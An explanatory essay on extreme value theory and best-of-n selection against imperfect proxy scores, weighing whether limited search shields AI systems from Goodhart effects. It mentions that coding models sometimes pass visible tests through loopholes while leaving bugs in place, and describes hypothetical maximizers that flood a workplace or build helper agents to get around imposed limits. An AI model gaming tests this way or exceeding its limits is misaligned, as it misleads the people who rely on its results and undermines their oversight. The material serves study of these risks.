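# Extreme value theory and how far limited search reaches into the tails of a proxy

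## What is the bounded-search objection, and why does it depend on probability tails?

Many AI systems produce several candidate answers, score each one, and keep the one with the highest score. The score usually stands in for something harder to measure, and it is sometimes wrong, so the winner may be the best candidate or merely the one whose score is most inflated. Extreme value theory, the branch of probability that deals with the largest of many random draws, helps predict which to expect and how that changes as the number of candidates grows. This matters for a long-running dispute in AI safety. Some writers argue that a powerful optimizer with a slightly wrong goal will choose something bizarre and harmful. The bounded-search objection is that real optimizers examine far too few options to find such a thing.

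Software repair is a simple case of choosing among scored options. In *Claude 4*, the May 2025 announcement of two language models, Anthropic describes a "high compute" test on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering problems. The model writes several patches for each problem in parallel. The procedure discards any patch that breaks the tests already visible in the project, and an internal scoring model picks the best of the rest. Compared with results without the extra attempts, this raised the share of problems solved from 72.5% to 79.4% for Claude Opus 4 and from 72.7% to 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4. Selecting on an imperfect score can therefore improve results, at least on average. These averages don't show what happened on the problems where the scoring model ranked a bad patch first.

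The *proxy score* is the number an optimizer selects on, an imperfect measure of what people want. Here it is the output of the scoring model. The *true value* is how good a candidate is by the standard the proxy was meant to capture, in this case whether the patch fixes the bug. The *error* is the proxy score minus the true value. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that its models sometimes complete tasks through shortcuts or loopholes. A patch produced this way may pass every visible test and earn a high score while leaving the bug in place, in which case the score is nearly all error.

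The *base distribution* is the distribution of candidates before any selection. For a given bug, it consists of all the patches the model might write, each with its probability. *Best of n* means drawing n independent candidates from the base distribution and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Anthropic's procedure is best of n with a filter applied first.

When the candidates are pieces of text, the scorer is often a *reward model*, which learns from human judgements to score a language model's outputs. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that people have to check a response carefully to decide how helpful or accurate it is, so OpenAI trains a model to predict their preferences and optimizes the prediction instead. Goodhart's law is the warning, first made in economics, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The *Goodhart effect*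 is the weakening or reversal of the link between proxy score and true value that comes from selecting on the proxy.

### The argument from the maximum

The fear of extreme choices rests on the argument in *Edge instantiation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) that, for most goals people might write down or teach to a machine, the highest-scoring option sits at an extreme edge of the space of options. To a human, that option looks like a very unnatural instance of the intended outcome, or like something else altogether.

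The leading example is a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile, with pictures of smiling people as training data. Yudkowsky replied that the option with the most smiles would be to fill the reachable universe with molecule-sized smiley faces. The goal contains no preference for small faces, but more faces fit into a given amount of matter when each one is smaller, so maximizing their number minimizes their size. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to drive the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. This claim is stronger than saying that instructions are ambiguous. A system that chose randomly among the readings of an ambiguous instruction would sometimes do something surprising and sometimes do the ordinary thing, whereas a maximizer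 would systematically choose the strange readings.

Patching the goal may not help much, because each patch removes one extreme and the new maximum lies at another. Yudkowsky imagines an agent whose task is to fill a cauldron and whose score rises with the amount of water, so it floods the workplace. If the designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other agents to carry the water. If they give it a score of 1 for at least four buckets in the cauldron and 0 otherwise, extra water no longer raises the score. But the agent can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building machines that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong, and it will do so if it maximizes expected score.

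Yudkowsky presents this as a hypothesis that rests on assumptions. One is that being capable does not by itself make an optimizer care about what people meant. Another is that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down in full. The hypothesis needs this second assumption because, with a complete specification, the highest-scoring option would be the best one.

Yudkowsky's original argument also makes the severity of the problem depend on how widely the agent searches, although he doesn't quantify this. A limited agent with a smile-based goal might have access only to strategies that please people in the ordinary way, and its designers would see nothing wrong. The molecular faces become a problem when the agent becomes able to find and carry out that option.

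### The objection

The bounded-search objection is that no real system ever finds the highest-scoring option. There are far too many possible plans or texts to evaluate them all, so a practical optimizer generates a modest number of candidates, by a process that mostly yields ordinary ones, and keeps the best. The best of five ordinary patches, for example, is still an ordinary patch, though perhaps a rather good one. On this view, even true and alarming facts about the highest-scoring option may have almost no bearing on the systems people build, because the strange options that score highest are never among the candidates.

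*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) states the main premise clearly. Katja Grace points out that utility maximization, which means always doing whatever scores best by a fixed measure of outcomes given one's beliefs, is computationally intractable, so every physical system that pursues goals can only approximate it. Grace calls such systems pseudo-agents and places them on a rough spectrum, with a thermostat at one end and, near the other, a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Grace suggests that many useful systems could sit well short of that far end and reliably bring about some outcome without looking for new and strange routes to it. This argument concerns both the kind of process that generates the behaviour and the number of candidates it searches, but probability theory can check only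 the part about the number.

Published candidate counts are often small. All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports that a coding agent rose from 60.6% to 66.4% on that benchmark when it made five attempts and a separate critic model chose among them. Codex, a commercial coding product, lets a user run two to four attempts at a task and pick one, according to *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026). WebGPT, an earlier question-answering system that browsed the web, used 64 candidates in one version, and OpenAI notes that even choosing the best of four significantly raised human preference ratings. These are counts of finished candidates at the last step. It is disputed whether they measure all the searching that went into a system, and a later section discusses this and the other disputed premises.

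### How rare, and how large

The objection is that a search over few candidates will find nothing extreme. "Extreme" can mean rare, so that the base distribution seldom produces such an option, or large, so that the option has a very high score or a very large error. A small n limits rarity and size in different ways.

If an option drawn from the base distribution has some property with probability p, then at least one of n independent draws has it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to np when np is small. With 64 candidates per search, a one-in-a-million option turns up in about one search out of 16,000. But if one in ten of a model's patches exploits a loophole in the tests, a search over five patches will include at least one of these 41% of the time. The same patch can be common for one model and extremely rare for another, so rarity is always relative to a base distribution.

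*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result of best-of-n selection depends mostly on roughly the top 1/n of the base distribution, ranked by score. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% about half the time. Even a severe defect in the scorer will almost never show up with so few candidates if it affects only the top millionth of the distribution.

Researchers often express this kind of reach as a *KL divergence*, which measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes of the new distribution P, where Q is the old distribution and log is the natural logarithm. A procedure that draws candidates until it finds one in the top 1% moves log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the base distribution. For best of n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n when no two candidates tie. That gives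 0.8 nats for five candidates and 3.2 for 64, and OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 takes around 60,000. Because the formula depends only on n and not on how the scores are spread out, it measures how selective the procedure was but not how high the winning score is.

To work out the size, we need to know the *tail*, the part of a distribution far above its typical values. We can describe it by the probability of exceeding a high threshold. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses the normal, Pareto (a power law) and beta distributions as examples of light, heavy and bounded tails. Everyday examples are heights, wealth and exam marks, respectively.

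A distribution is *light-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a threshold falls at least exponentially fast as the threshold rises. Adult heights are roughly light-tailed. Suppose men's heights in some country follow a normal distribution with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm. One man in a thousand is then taller than about 197 cm, and one in a million is taller than about 208 cm, so searching for someone a thousand times rarer adds less than 12 cm.

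In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x rises. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the usual formal version, which is that this probability multiplied by e^(tx) grows without limit for any positive t, however small. Power laws and the log-normal distribution both satisfy this. Wealth is the familiar example. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, opens with a remark by the writer Clay Shirky that the top 1% of the population controls 35% of the wealth. If wealth followed a power law with exactly that share at the top, the fortune that one person in a million exceeds would be about 200 times the fortune that one in a thousand exceeds, for the same step in rarity as in the heights example.

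A *bounded* distribution has a ceiling. If one student in a thousand gets more than 97 marks out of 100, searching through a million students, or a billion, can add at most three marks. A bounded distribution is technically also light-tailed, because the probability above the ceiling is zero, but it helps to treat it separately because the ceiling changes how the sample maximum behaves.

A language model with a limited input length can read only finitely many texts, so any reward over those texts has a highest value and cannot be heavy-tailed in the technical sense. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. Wealth is heavy-tailed only in this sense, since the amount of money in the world is finite.

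If a system compares 64 candidates, we know roughly how rare its winner can be. Whether the winner's score is a little above the typical score or hundreds of times larger depends on the tail and on how quickly the maximum grows with the number of candidates.

Best of n uses only the ranking of the scores, as Gui and colleagues stress. Replacing every score with its logarithm leaves the winning patch and its true value unchanged, even though the logarithm of a power-law quantity is light-tailed. We therefore cannot judge the winner's worth from the tail of the raw scores alone. We also need to know how the score divides into true value and error, with both on the same scale. A candidate might rank first out of 64 because its true value is well above the rest or because its error is unusually large, and the relative weight of the tails of true value and error determines which is more likely.

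## How far above a typical candidate is the best of n?

The number of candidates largely determines what share of the base distribution the winner outscores. The winner's score also depends on the tail. With a million candidates, it might be five standard deviations above the average or a thousand times the typical value, depending on how heavy the tail is.

### The winner's rank

A candidate's quantile is the fraction of the base distribution with a lower proxy score. If ties never happen, a random draw's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The best of n has a quantile below a given value u only if all n candidates do, which has probability u^n. The winner's average quantile is therefore n/(n + 1), or 83% for five candidates and 98.5% for 64.

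Individual searches vary widely around this average. When n is large, the best candidate has a 63% chance of being in the top 1/n of the base distribution, a 95% chance of being in the top 3/n, and a 5% chance of being in the top 1/(20n). So when each search covers 1,000 candidates, about one search in 20 finds something that the base distribution produces less than once in 20,000 draws.

The same fraction limits the win rate, which is how often the winner outscores one fresh draw from the base distribution. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is at most n/(n + 1). Their intuition is that each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the highest, and n of them belong to the search. Ties can only lower the win rate. A win rate judged by the proxy is a poor guide to extremes because it rises only from 98.5% with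 64 candidates to 99.9% with a thousand, even if the top score grows enormously.

### No outcome becomes more than n times as likely

Let A be any set of outcomes with probability p under the base distribution. The winner can belong to A only if at least one of the n candidates does, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is at most np, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

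This proof assumes nothing about the scorer. Even if the scorer is badly wrong, or an adversary designed it to favour A, best of n returns a candidate in A at most n times as often as a single draw does. The np bound also holds when the draws are dependent, provided that each draw, taken alone, has probability p of landing in A.

A scorer reaches the first bound, 1 − (1 − p)^n, by ranking everything in A above everything else. Outcomes further down the ranking gain less probability or lose some. Beirami and colleagues show that the exact probability of best of n returning a particular outcome is F^n − G^n, where F is the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than the outcome and G is the share that scores strictly lower. For an outcome with a small base probability at quantile u, this is about n·u^(n−1) times the base probability. With 64 candidates the multiplier is 64 at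 the very top, 34 at the 99th percentile and 1 near the 94th, so best of 64 makes roughly the top 6% of the base distribution more common and everything else rarer.

If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing some catastrophic plan on each attempt, best of 64 has at most a 64-in-a-billion chance of choosing it, however high its flawed score. This argument is the firmest support that probability theory gives the bounded-search objection. It requires no assumption about tails, but the plan must be rare for the model that writes the candidates.

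### Averages over the top of the ranking

The winner's quantile also determines its average true value. Let Q(u) be the average true value of candidates at quantile u, and let V(n) be the average true value of the best of n. Then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n u^(n−1) du.

A candidate at quantile u wins when the other n − 1 candidates all fall below it, which has probability u^(n−1), and any of the n candidates could win. Gui and colleagues base their analysis on this identity and credit it to earlier work by Khalaf and colleagues. If Q is flat, the score carries no information about quality, and selecting by it has no benefit. If Q rises linearly from 0 to 1, V(n) is n/(n + 1), so most of the benefit comes from the first few candidates.

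Gui and colleagues also work out what one more candidate contributes:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ u^n (1 − u) dQ(u).

A new candidate changes the result only if it beats the current best, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1). When it does, the true value changes by the difference in Q between the old winner's quantile and the new one's. In the expected change, the slope of Q at quantile u has weight u^n (1 − u), which peaks at u = n/(n + 1). The effect of adding a 65th candidate therefore depends mainly on the scorer's accuracy around the 98.5th percentile, and hardly at all on its accuracy for ordinary candidates.

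Faults that lie higher than that have little effect on best of n. Suppose two scorers have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of candidates, and true value runs from 0 to 1. Gui and colleagues prove that the average results of best of n under the two scorers differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n, which is again at most nδ. They call this the "invisible tails" bound. If a scorer works well except in its top one in a thousand, where every candidate is worthless, the fault lowers the average result by at most 0.5 percentage points with five candidates and 6 points with 64. The limit rises to 63 points with a thousand candidates and nearly 100 with ten thousand.

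The bound is reassuring about small searches, but it also limits what we can learn from them about larger ones. Good performance with 64 candidates doesn't rule out poor performance with 64,000. Gui and colleagues show that, for any results measured with up to K candidates, there is another scorer that would have produced almost the same results up to K but does no better than picking at random as n grows further.

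### Three limits for the highest score

Converting a candidate's rank into a score requires knowing the tail of the score distribution. Extreme value theory's Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, developed between 1927 and 1943, does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages.

Write M_n for the highest of n independent scores from the same distribution. As n grows, M_n climbs or closes in on a ceiling, so the theorem concerns the rescaled quantity (M_n − b_n)/a_n, where b_n follows the location of the maximum and a_n its spread. If some choice of these constants makes the distribution of the rescaled maximum settle down to a limit that is not a single point, then that limit, up to a shift and a change of units, is one of three:

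- The Gumbel distribution, exp(−e^(−z)), which is the limit for normal and exponential scores.
- The Fréchet distribution, exp(−z^(−α)) for positive z, which is the limit for power laws with tail index α.
- The Weibull distribution, exp(−(−z)^k) for negative z, which is the limit for scores with a ceiling when the probability of coming within x of the ceiling shrinks like x^k.

The formula exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)) covers all three cases. The shape parameter ξ is 1/α for the Fréchet distribution and −1/k for the Weibull, and the formula approaches the Gumbel distribution as ξ goes to zero.

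The theorem is conditional. It doesn't promise that a limit exists, and for some discrete distributions, such as the geometric, there is none.

Yano and colleagues apply the theorem to best of n and pair light tails with the Gumbel limit, heavy tails with the Fréchet and bounded scores with the Weibull. This pairing is right for their example distributions but does not hold in general. The Gumbel class also contains the log-normal and several other heavy-tailed distributions, so a Gumbel limit does not show that a tail is light.

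### How fast the top score grows

We can estimate the highest of n scores without the full theorem. Let t be the score that, on average, one of the n candidates exceeds, so that n · P(S > t) = 1, where S is the score of a single draw. The maximum stays below t with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37% for large n, so t is a reasonable estimate of it. How fast t grows with n depends strongly on the tail of the score distribution.

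For an exponential score with mean 1, P(S > t) is e^(−t), so t = log n.

For a normal score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, P(S > t) is close to e^(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)). The denominator matters much less than the exponential. Leaving it out and setting the exponential equal to 1/n gives t = √(2 log n).

If the tail has the form e^(−t^θ), the level that a candidate exceeds with probability 1/n is t = (log n)^(1/θ). This level grows at the normal distribution's rate when θ is 2 and at the exponential's when θ is 1, and any θ below 1 makes the tail heavy. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study variables with tails no heavier than this, up to constants, which statisticians call sub-Weibull. (The name refers to the ordinary Weibull distribution, which has no ceiling and whose maxima have a Gumbel limit.)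 For θ below 1, they prove that the expected maximum grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). Independent draws from a Weibull distribution grow at that rate, so the exponent is the best possible. Their upper bound holds even if the candidates aren't independent.

For a power law with P(S > t) = t^(−α), setting the probability to 1/n gives t = n^(1/α). So t grows as a power of n rather than logarithmically.

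If a score has a ceiling and a candidate comes within x of it with probability x^k, the best of n candidates falls short of the ceiling by about n^(−1/k). For a uniform score, k = 1 and the gap is about 1/n.

Going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles log n. By these formulas, the top score grows by a factor of 1.4 for a normal distribution, 2 for an exponential, 4 for a sub-Weibull tail with θ = ½, and 32 for a power law with index 2.

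The estimates are rough, but exact expected values are available for the standard cases. This table uses a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an exponential with mean 1, a Pareto with tail index 2 and minimum 1, and a uniform from 0 to 1.

| Distribution of scores | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
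| Normal | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 4.86 |
| Exponential | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 | 14.4 |
| Pareto, index 2 | 5.7 | 17.7 | 56 | 1,772 |

The uniform row is n/(n + 1), and the exponential row is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The normal distribution has no simple formula like these. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a page on Gwern.net, lists values from numerical integration for every n up to 200. For larger samples, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer the approximation (0.2069 log log n + 0.942)^4, which they recommend for n from 2 to 100 million. It gives 4.87 for a million draws.

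If scores are normally distributed, the best score rises slowly with the number of candidates, which supports the bounded-search objection. On average, the best of five is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 is 2.3 above. Going from 64 candidates to about 60,000, the number OpenAI associates with a KL divergence of 10 nats, is nearly a thousandfold increase, but it would raise the average best score by less than two standard deviations, to 4.3.

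Experiments usually use values of n from the left half of the table. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested best of n on reasoning problems with up to 512 candidates per problem. The best of 512 averages 3.0 standard deviations above the mean if scores are normal, and 40 times the minimum possible score if they follow the Pareto distribution in the table.

Doubling the number of candidates from 100 to 200 raises the expected top score by 0.24 for the normal distribution and by 0.69 for the exponential. It multiplies the score by 1.41 for the Pareto and halves the distance to the ceiling for the uniform. After a million candidates, another doubling adds only 0.14 for the normal but still adds 0.69 for the exponential. It also still multiplies the Pareto score by 1.41, because the proportional gain from each doubling never declines under a power law.

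Best of n uses only ranks, so these rates affect which candidate wins only when they apply to true value and error measured in the same units. In that case, either a high true value or a large error can produce the top score.

### The normal limit arrives slowly

The formula √(2 log n) is often used in discussions of best of n, but it is too high at realistic sample sizes. It gives 2.15 for ten candidates and 3.03 for a hundred, while the true averages are 1.54 and 2.51. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* calls it "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples". Even for ten billion draws, it gives 6.79 when the true value is about 6.45.

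Yano and colleagues get a closer estimate by using a location constant that subtracts (log log n + log 4π)/(2√(2 log n)) from √(2 log n). Adding the mean of the Gumbel limit, in the right units, then gives 1.79 for ten candidates, which is still 16% too high, and 2.61 for a hundred, which is 4% too high. The remaining error arises because the rescaled maximum of normal draws approaches the Gumbel shape very slowly. The error in that approximation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/log n, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of candidates.

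For a search over five or ten candidates, then, exact values are much safer than the limit theorem. For normal scores, √(2 log n) overestimates how far such a small search reaches.

### The log-normal, between the two

A log-normal quantity has a normally distributed logarithm. If the logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the largest of n draws is around e^(σ√(2 log n)). This grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any positive power of n. For large enough n, the largest draw is therefore bigger than it would be with any sub-Weibull tail and smaller than it would be with any power law.

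"Eventually" can be a long way off. Take σ = 1 and compare the height that one draw in n exceeds with the same height for the Pareto distribution with index 2:

| | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 3.6 | 10.2 | 22 | 116 |
| Pareto, index 2 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |

The two are practically the same up to a hundred candidates, but differ by almost a factor of nine at a million. They diverge because a log-normal tail looks like a power law whose index keeps rising. The local index of this distribution is about 1.8 near the top tenth, 2.7 near the top hundredth, and about 5 near the top millionth.

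This is why the log-normal is classified in two ways. Gui and colleagues group it with the power laws because it is heavy-tailed, which is the property that matters when inferring quality from an extreme score. Under the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, it belongs with the normal because its maximum, suitably rescaled, has a Gumbel limit. Both classifications are correct. For a search of moderate size, however, the limit class hardly matters, because the best candidate's score depends on the part of the tail that n candidates reach.

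### The size of an overshoot

Expected values don't show how much the winning score varies from one search to the next. With a hundred normal candidates, the top score has a standard deviation of 0.43, and only one search in a hundred ends above 3.7. With a hundred Pareto candidates of index 2, half of all searches end below about 12, but one in a hundred ends above 100. These rare searches contribute a lot to the average of 17.7 in the table. For power laws with an index of 1 or less, they contribute so much that the expected maximum is infinite for every n.

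A companion theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan describes how far a score exceeds a high threshold once it has passed it. For the same distributions that have one of the three limits, the excess over a threshold h approximately follows a *generalized Pareto distribution* when h is high:

P(S − h > y, given that S > h) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The shape ξ is the same as in the formula for maxima, and σ is now a scale that can change with the threshold. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail, ξ = 0 gives the exponential e^(−y/σ), and a negative ξ gives a finite upper limit.

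The shape of the tail determines how far scores that pass a threshold exceed it on average. A standard normal score that passes 3 exceeds it by 0.28 on average, and one that passes 4 exceeds it by 0.23. An exponential score with mean 1 exceeds any threshold it passes by an average of 1. For a Pareto score with index 2, the average excess equals the threshold, so scores above 10 average 20 and scores above 100 average 200. A uniform score exceeds the threshold by an average of half the distance from the threshold to the maximum.

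These overshoots account for the growth of the maximum. The nth exponential candidate has a 1/n chance of beating all the earlier ones, and when it does, it beats the previous best by 1 on average, so it adds 1/n to the expected top score. These additions make up the sum behind the exponential row. For normal scores, the average overshoot also shrinks as the record rises, so the maximum grows even more slowly.

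Suppose an error causes damage only above some threshold, and the harm depends on the error's size. Then it matters how far the error overshoots the threshold. If errors are normally distributed, a candidate that crosses the threshold will usually only just cross it. If they follow a power law, the first candidate to cross may have an error two or ten times the threshold, and nobody could have predicted that from the earlier candidates.

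Statisticians also use the theorem to extrapolate from the largest observations in a sample to values larger than any observed. The extrapolation is only as good as their estimate of ξ, and ξ is hard to estimate for real reward models.

### KL divergence and the best of n

The earlier formula for the KL divergence of best of n follows from the same density of quantiles. At quantile u, selection multiplies probability by n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that multiplier over winners, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Since the winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1), the average of log u is −1/n, and the result is

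KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For large n, this is about log n − 1 nats. The calculation is exact when the score has a continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero.

Language models have finitely many possible outputs, and the same output can turn up twice. Many papers nonetheless treated the divergence formula as an equality until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound in this setting. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best of n returns the better output almost every time, but its divergence from the original model can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.2 nats for 64 candidates and keeps rising with n.

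The size of the gap depends on how likely repeats are. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 64 candidates, the error is below 0.01 nats if every output has a probability under about one in a million. Long answers generally meet this condition easily, but short ones may not. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B questions with few plausible answers, such as the capital of France, the formula was already loose at around 20 candidates. In a uniform distribution over L outputs, the true divergence levels off once n is near L, because the search has probably found the best output by then.

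Researchers often plot these experiments as score against KL divergence, which is roughly log n − 1, so the growth rates in n determine the shapes of the curves. The expected top score rises linearly with KL for an exponential tail, like the square root of KL for a normal tail, and like e^(KL/α) for a power law with index α. A curve that bends upwards is a warning that the search is reaching into a heavy tail.

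A search can also keep drawing until a candidate clears a threshold, as a programmer might keep asking for patches until one passes every test. Beirami and colleagues compare this rule with best of n. If the threshold admits the top 1/n of the base distribution, the rule needs n draws on average and moves log n nats from that distribution, almost one nat more than best of n. Its result is also about twice as close to the top of the ranking on average, because best of n sometimes returns a candidate below the threshold and this rule never does. So simple search rules that use the same average number of draws can reach different distances into the tail.

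The np bound limits rare events far more strictly than KL divergence does. KL is an average, so it can stay small while one very rare outcome becomes enormously more likely. Another procedure with the same KL as best of 64, 3.2 nats, could choose, one time in ten, an event that the base distribution produces less than once in a quadrillion draws. Best of 64 can't do this, because it multiplies no probability by more than 64. Zhang and colleagues use Rényi divergence, a family of measures that weights large increases in probability more heavily than KL does. For best of n, these measures are also about log n when n is large. Zhang and colleagues use this to derive a limit of order (log n)^(1/θ) on how much best of n can raise the average proxy score under sub-Weibull tails. They also note that for heavy-tailed scores, a limit on KL alone permits an arbitrarily large increase. Knowing that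 an optimizer has moved only three nats is therefore much weaker evidence of limited reach than knowing that it took the best of 64 independent draws.

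## How much of the winner's score is luck when only a few options are compared?

Even in a search over three options whose scoring errors average zero, the winning score will be too high on average. This is because an option is more likely to come first when its error is positive. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 article in *Management Science*.

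### Three options

In the article's simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Since the chosen option is worth zero, its score is entirely luck, and anyone who believes the estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

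Luck matters less when the options differ. The article also covered this case, but an error in the simulation made its disappointment figures too low. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the article, give these figures for three options with true values a distance Δ apart:

| Δ | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
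| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The winner's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value whenever each option's errors average zero, even if the errors are correlated or not normally distributed. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which is right on average. So the highest estimate averages at least the best option's true value, and the winner's true value can't be higher than that.

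Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the forecast too optimistic but does not make the decision bad. Gelman's work with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu concerns plans with many two-way choices. If a planner intends to take the better-looking option in whatever situation arises, the errors in the chosen options' estimates are biased upwards, so averaging over the situations does not cancel them. With two equally good options and standard normal errors, each choice contributes an average overestimate of 0.56.

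### A hundred candidates of varying quality

Now suppose candidates vary in quality, and true value and error are independent and both standard normal. The proxy score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2. The largest of a hundred standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the winning score among a hundred candidates averages √2 times that, or 3.55. Since true value and error have the same distribution and the score is their sum, each makes up half of the winning score on average, which gives 1.77 of true value and 1.77 of luck.

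Choosing directly by true value would have found a candidate worth 2.51 on average. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use this comparison in *Valuing Winners* to split the overestimate into two parts. On average, the winning score exceeds the best available true value by 1.04, and the best available true value exceeds the winner's true value by 0.73. The 0.73 is the *regret*, the value the chooser loses by not having the best candidate. The 1.04 affects only the chooser's expectations.

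The same calculation works for other numbers of candidates:

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The share of luck is the same in every search, whether it covers five candidates or a million. To put this generally, let σ_V and σ_E be the standard deviations of true value and error, and let m(n) be the average maximum of n standard normal draws. The correlation between score and true value is

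ρ = σ_V / √(σ_V² + σ_E²).

The winner's true value is then on average ρ · σ_V · m(n) above a typical candidate's. Error makes up a fraction 1 − ρ² of the winning score's lead over the average score. This fraction depends on how noisy the scorer is, not on n.

Since m(n) increases with n, adding a candidate always raises the winner's average true value if ρ is positive, even when the scorer is terrible. If errors are about ten times as spread out as true values, ρ is 0.1. The highest-scoring of a hundred candidates then has, on average, a score of about 25 and a true value of 0.25, both in standard deviations of true value. Luck accounts for 99% of that score, but choosing this candidate is still better on average than choosing one at random.

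A single search can still pick a winner that is worse than the average candidate. In the example where true value and error are equally variable, this happens with probability exactly 1/(n + 1) when there are n candidates, or one search in six with five candidates and one in 101 with a hundred.

High scores still reflect true value as well as luck because, under a normal distribution, very large values are much rarer than moderately large ones. A score of 4 could come from a true value of 2 and an error of 2, or from a true value of 0 and an error of 4, but the first combination has about 55 times the probability density of the second. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* illustrates this with a plot of true value against score. The contours are ellipses, and the average true value at each score lies on a straight line. The line is less steep than the long axis of the ellipses, but it still rises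 as the score increases. The post concludes that such a proxy is "inefficient, but it’s not doomed".

If errors behaved like this, a system would not need a small search to be safe. Increasing the number of candidates from 64 to 64 billion would widen the gap between the winner's score and its true value, but the winner would still be better on average. The bounded-search objection is meant to answer a danger that arises only with a different kind of error, such as one that has a heavier tail than true value or one that depends on the candidate's quality.

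### Oil leases and genes

Bidders can suffer from the same bias. In a common-value auction, the prize is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows exactly how much. The standard example is the right to drill for oil on a tract of seabed. Each company estimates the value of the oil, and the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winner's is probably too high. This is the *winner's curse*, and Thaler (1988) credits the idea to a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. They claimed it explained why oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases.

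The auction resembles Smith and Winkler's example of three equal options, with the number of bidders as n, because all the companies are estimating the value of the same tract and their estimates differ only by error. If five companies make equally good, independent estimates with normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by 1.16 standard deviations on average. Thaler suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class to demonstrate the effect. Very probably, the average bid will be below the value of the coins and the winning bid will be above it.

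A company that understands the problem can bid less than its estimate, and should reduce its bid further when it has more rivals. Economists have long argued about whether real bidders suffer from the curse, according to the survey *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*. The statistical claim has stronger support. A mathematical model in *On Competitive Bidding* supports Capen, Clapp and Campbell's hypothesis and extends it to more general conditions.

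Genetics offers a better test because researchers can measure the same effect again in new people. A genome-wide association study tests around a million genetic variants for links to a trait such as height. Researchers then take the few variants that pass a strict statistical threshold and try to confirm them in a separate sample. A lucky error helps a variant pass, so selecting by threshold inflates the estimated effects for the same reason that picking the best of n does.

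In *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, Palmer and Pe'er (2017) examined 100 papers that had tried to confirm 1,652 such findings. If the original effect sizes had been accurate, about 1,498 of the findings should have passed a conventional significance test in the new samples, but only 793 did. After correcting the effect sizes for the winner's curse, Palmer and Pe'er predicted that 888 would pass.

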